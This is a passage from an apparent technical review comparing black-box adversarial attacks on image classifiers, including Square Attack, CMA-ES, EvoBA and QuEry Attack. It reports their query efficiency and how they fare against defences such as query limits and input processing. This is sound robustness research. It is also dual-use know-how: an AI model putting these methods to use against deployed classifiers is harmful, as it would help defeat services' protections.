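The gap between the (1+1)-ES and CMA-ES was widest on the harder attacks. With epsilon at 0.01, the (1+1)-ES succeeded on 22.1% of images against ResNet-50 and CMA-ES on 83.5%. With epsilon at 0.09, the figures were 95.3% and 100%. The (1+1)-ES needed a median of only two queries at that setting, so most of its success came from random patterns. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the (1+1)-ES succeeded on 6.2% of images, NES on 4.2% and CMA-ES on 77.1%.

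### Square patches on a fixed schedule

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is close to a (1+1)-ES, since it keeps one parent and accepts a change only if the loss improves. But its step size follows a preset schedule instead of adapting to success or failure. The attack starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide and randomly shifts each stripe's colour channels up or down by $\epsilon$. In every round, it picks a square at a random position and sets the perturbation in each colour channel to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ throughout the square. The image therefore stays at a corner of the box, except at pixels that are already nearly black or white.

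The square covers 5% of the image at first. With a limit of 10,000 queries, its area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. In a 299-by-299 image, the square's side shrinks from 67 pixels to 4.

The table gives the untargeted results on InceptionV3 with epsilon at 0.05. The figures for the two versions of CMA-ES come from the 2019 paper. The last column counts each failure as the full 10,000 queries, as before.

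| Attack | Failure rate | Average over successes | Median | Average with failures charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 226 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 | 566 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, discrete form | 2.3% | 424 | 20 | 644 |
| CMA-ES, continuous form | 0.8% | 630 | 259 | 705 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues left the Cauchy (1+1)-ES out of this comparison. In the 2019 results, it averaged 766 queries counting failed attacks, more than three times the average for Square Attack. The two papers used different samples of images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

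A search with no adaptation thus did better than CMA-ES, which adapts the size and shape of its steps. The proposals seem to be the reason, and the paper tested them by changing one feature at a time on ResNet-50. All the versions below used the same schedule, started from stripes and succeeded on every image.

| Pixels changed in each step | Signs | Average queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| scattered at random | separate for every pixel | 401 | 48 |
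| scattered at random | one per colour channel | 339 | 53 |
| square | separate for every pixel | 153 | 15 |
| rectangle | one per colour channel | 93 | 16 |
| square | one per colour channel | 73 | 11 |

Varying the shape and signs of the change made a 5.5-fold difference in the average number of queries. Size mattered less, as the average stayed below 140 queries when the initial square covered anywhere from 1.25% to 40% of the image. CMA-ES with tiles needed 270 queries on the same network, fewer than the versions of Square Attack that scattered their changes. The fixed schedule was therefore no advantage in itself, and Square Attack's lead came from its use of squares.

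The paper attributes the advantage of squares to the filters in a network's first layer. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers its whole field of view. If an attack changes 100 pixels in a 10-by-10 square, a 3-by-3 filter fits inside at 64 positions. In a 5-by-20 rectangle it fits at 54, and among 100 scattered pixels it hardly ever fits. Tiles use the same property, but the 2019 attack fixed their size and position in advance, while Square Attack can place a patch anywhere.

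Using one sign per channel assumes that neighbouring pixels should change together. If the gradient alternated in sign like a checkerboard, the contributions inside an even-sided square would cancel out, so the paper's convergence proof covers only the version with a separate sign for every pixel. On smooth functions without a cap, the proof guarantees that the smallest expected gradient found in $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the search approaches a critical point.

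Like a coordinate-wise Cauchy step, a step of Square Attack makes large changes in a few places. It leaves the rest of the image unchanged, whereas a Cauchy step can flip hundreds of signs all over the image.

### What the targeted results rule out

Square Attack also succeeded on all 1,000 images in a targeted test on InceptionV3 with a limit of 100,000 queries. It averaged 4,584 queries, compared with 6,662 for CMA-ES. This helps explain why the Cauchy (1+1)-ES reached only 83.2%.

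Square Attack stays at the corners of the box, so the corners must contain enough targeted adversarial examples. This counts against the possible explanation that the best targeted changes lie well inside the box. Another possible explanation was that the (1+1)-ES accepts or rejects each change as a whole. This is probably a handicap only when each change affects the entire image. Square Attack also accepts or rejects each change as a whole, but most of its changes are small and local, so a good change in one region seldom comes with damage in another.

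Meunier and colleagues expected targeted attacks to need more precision and so to favour methods such as diagonal CMA-ES, which learn a separate step size for each coordinate. In their own test, diagonal CMA-ES failed on 6% of the images. Square Attack failed on none, so good proposals can make up for the lack of separate step sizes.

The loss function also made a difference. In untargeted attacks, Square Attack minimises the margin, which is the true label's score minus the highest score of any other label. In targeted attacks it uses the cross-entropy, as the 2019 attack did, because the targeted version of the margin loss worked less well. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that the strongest competing label kept changing, so successive updates tended to cancel each other.

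### Two evolutionary attacks without step-size adaptation

*EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) limits the number of pixels that change but not the size of each change. In the version used for colour images, it picks one pixel per generation and makes between 15 and 30 offspring, each with a different random colour at that pixel. The best offspring replaces the parent even if it is worse than the parent. EvoBA has no adaptive parameters, since the number of pixels per step and the number of offspring stay constant.

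Each EvoBA step can give one pixel any colour while leaving the others unchanged, which is an extreme case of making a few long moves. EvoBA succeeded on all 2,000 CIFAR-10 images tested, with an average of 179 queries, and on all 50 ImageNet images, with an average of 1,242 queries and a median of 729. On ImageNet, it changed about 82 of roughly 50,000 pixels per image. Long moves in very few pixels can therefore be enough, though the individual changes can be far larger than an epsilon of 0.05 allows. The paper has no adaptive version for comparison, so it is unclear whether adaptation would have helped.

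*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) introduces QuEry Attack, which combines Square Attack's proposals with a population of 70 images. It mixes pairs of images by swapping a run of pixels, and it changes random squares. The squares shrink after preset numbers of queries, much as in Square Attack, so neither method adapts its step size.

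The evaluation of QuEry Attack used 200 images per dataset. On InceptionV3 with epsilon at 12/255 (about 0.047), QuEry Attack succeeded on all 200 ImageNet images with a median of 22 queries, while Square Attack succeeded on 95.5% with a median of 32. With epsilon at 6/255, QuEry Attack succeeded on 99.5% with a median of 276 queries, and Square Attack on 99.0% with a median of 263.

The Square Attack results in this comparison look too low. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a 99.7% success rate on InceptionV3 at almost the same epsilon with only 10,000 queries, while Lapid and colleagues allowed 84,000. In Lapid and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test on the same architecture, Square Attack's success rate fell from 95.5% to 89.5% as epsilon rose from 6/255 to 24/255. A larger box contains every adversarial example in the smaller one, so a sound attack shouldn't do worse with a larger epsilon.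 The implementation or its settings probably caused the low results, so the comparison is weak evidence that using a population improves on Square Attack.

Another line of work learns the proposals from data. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) notes that earlier attacks based on evolution strategies sampled from a simple Gaussian. It replaces the Gaussian with a neural network that models which changes are likely to be adversarial for a given image, and reports that the network captures them more accurately. Using a heavier-tailed distribution, such as the Cauchy, is a different remedy for the Gaussian's weaknesses.

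### Learning when to shrink the squares

Square Attack already has good proposals, so it is a useful test of whether adaptation adds anything. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) replaced Square Attack's schedule with a controller, a small neural network that chooses the size of each square from the number of queries so far and the recent share of successful steps. A second controller chooses the colours.

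They trained both controllers on a single CIFAR-10 network whose gradients they could compute, adjusting them so that each step would raise the loss as much as possible. The finished controllers need no gradients, so an attacker can use them against a black-box model.

The size controller learned something like the one-fifth rule. In simulations with a constant success rate, it shrank the squares more slowly when that rate was higher. But it shrank them at every success rate, whereas the one-fifth rule would keep the step size constant when 20% of steps succeed.

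The tests measured robust accuracy, the share of all images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The table compares the learned version with the better of two fixed schedules on 16 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks.

| Query limit | Average reduction in robust accuracy | Range over the 16 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 points | 3.1 to 5.6 |
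| 1,000 | 3.87 points | 2.7 to 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 points | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 points | −0.1 to 1.0 |

Choosing the square size well helps most when queries are scarce. With 5,000 queries, an attack that uses a fixed schedule has enough queries left to recover from trying squares of the wrong size. On one of the networks, all of the gain at 500 queries came from the size controller and none from the colour controller.

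Part of the gain may come from a better schedule rather than from adapting to the success rate. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet, robust accuracy after 500 queries was 59.8% with the original schedule, 54.6% with a second fixed schedule and 52.5% with the learned controller. The second fixed schedule therefore achieved 5.2 points of the 7.3-point reduction. The experiments do not include a controller that receives only the number of queries, which would show how much the success rate adds.

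The learned version made a much larger difference in targeted attacks. On an ordinary ResNet-50, 34.4% of all test images still resisted Square Attack after 5,000 queries, but only 12.1% resisted the learned version. On InceptionV3, the figures were 59.8% and 49.5%. In untargeted attacks on InceptionV3, the original schedule was slightly better from 2,500 queries onward.

The original schedule also requires the attacker to decide in advance how many queries to make, because it scales with the query limit. A rule based on success, such as the one-fifth rule, adapts without needing a preset limit.

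### Cauchy directions in a label-only attack

If a classifier returns only a label, the (1+1)-ES has no score to compare. Boundary Attack avoids this by starting from an image the classifier already gets wrong, usually one covered in heavy noise, and moving towards the original. A step succeeds if the classifier is still wrong.

Srinivasan, Kuruoglu and colleagues (2019), in *Black-Box Decision based Adversarial Attack with Symmetric α-stable Distribution*, describe how a decision-based attack adjusts its steps. In each round, the attack takes a random sideways step, which keeps the distance from the original image constant, and a short step inwards. It aims for about half of the sideways steps to leave the image misclassified. It lengthens the inward step when too many tries succeed and shortens it when too few do. This adjustment follows the same principle as the one-fifth rule, with a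 different target success rate, and requires only the model's predicted labels.

They replaced the Gaussian with other members of the stable family, which includes the Cauchy distribution. They justify these steps with the usual argument that if the boundary between labels has some structure along the pixel axes, a step that changes few pixels is less likely to cross it.

The experiment tests the effect of preferring certain axes more directly than the 2019 comparison, because the attack rescales every random step to a set length. This removes the heavy tail in length and leaves only the direction random. A rescaled spherical Cauchy step would have the same distribution as a rescaled Gaussian step, so the Gaussian run also serves as the spherical control that the 2019 experiments lacked. Any consistent difference from the Gaussian run must come from the preference for certain axes.

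The table gives the median size of the remaining change after at most 5,000 steps, for 1,000 images from each dataset. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. The two datasets use different scales for pixel values.

| Measure of the change | MNIST, Gaussian | MNIST, Cauchy | CIFAR-10, Gaussian | CIFAR-10, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 10.73 | 8.54 | 755 | 700 |
| Euclidean length | 1.39 | 1.30 | 20.45 | 19.39 |
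| Largest single change | 0.56 | 0.58 | 2.47 | 2.43 |

Cauchy directions reduced the Euclidean length by 5 to 6%. They also reduced the sum of changes by 20% on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10. This is less surprising, because steps concentrated in few pixels produce sparser changes. The paper reports no repeated runs or significance tests. On CIFAR-10, nearly every run used all 5,000 steps, so the Gaussian search might have matched the Cauchy search with more steps.

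These results suggest that the pixel axes have some special importance for a classifier. But they offer little support for using Cauchy steps under a cap on each pixel, because the largest single change barely shrank on CIFAR-10 and grew slightly on MNIST. They also can't show whether very long steps help, since the attack never takes them.

None of the later papers described above compares Cauchy with Gaussian steps, so they neither confirm nor contradict the advantage that Meunier and colleagues found. They also don't show how a Cauchy search would perform with a better step-size rule. On the published figures, the (1+1)-ES with Cauchy steps is a reasonable choice for quick untargeted attacks, but Square Attack is just as simple and does better on nearly every measure. Square Attack has also stayed in use. Croce and Hein included it in AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring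 robustness, and *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) describes it as a strong baseline.

### Limits on practical use

A service that hides some of its classifier's scores hinders some attacks more than others. EvoBA needs only the top label and its probability, as Ilie and colleagues point out. An untargeted (1+1)-ES that uses cross-entropy can also work with just these, because the true label is the top label as long as the classifier is right. Square Attack also needs the second-highest score to compute its margin. A targeted attack needs the target label's score, which a service that lists only its top few labels may never return.

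Many deployed models restrict the number of queries, according to *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020). A limit of 100 queries per image would still allow many of the easy untargeted attacks to succeed, but it would stop nearly all the targeted attacks described here, which typically take thousands of queries.

A service could also look for suspicious sequences of queries. All the images that a capped attack submits lie within epsilon of the same original, so they closely resemble each other. Yatsura and colleagues suggest refusing to answer a series of such similar inputs. They expect this to defeat most attacks that use scores, including their own, but don't test it. Its success would depend on whether the service could connect queries that an attacker had spread over several accounts or mixed with unrelated images.

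Simple image processing offers much less protection. Lapid and colleagues processed InceptionV3's input images with JPEG compression, reduced colour depth or smoothing. With epsilon at 6/255, QuEry Attack still succeeded on 99.5% of ImageNet images in each case, using a median of at most 311 queries.

A search that keeps one parent should be more affected by randomness in the classifier, just as it is by the random signs in the discrete form of the 2019 attack. Even so, Square Attack defeated a randomised defence that averages the network's outputs over random points around the image. At an epsilon of 8/255, the defended ImageNet network had a robust accuracy of 76.1% under PGD and 0.4% under Square Attack. The averaging may have made the loss steady enough for the search to work, so a defence that returned noisier scores could be harder to attack this way.

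PGD did badly there because some defences make a network's gradients uninformative without removing its adversarial examples. Direct search doesn't use gradients, so it can still find those examples. Adversarial training is harder to overcome. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Yatsura and colleagues attacked classified 83.3% of unaltered images correctly. Their learned version of Square Attack reduced this to 63.9% with 500 queries and 49.8% with 5,000, while the reference value for the network's robust accuracy was 43.2%.
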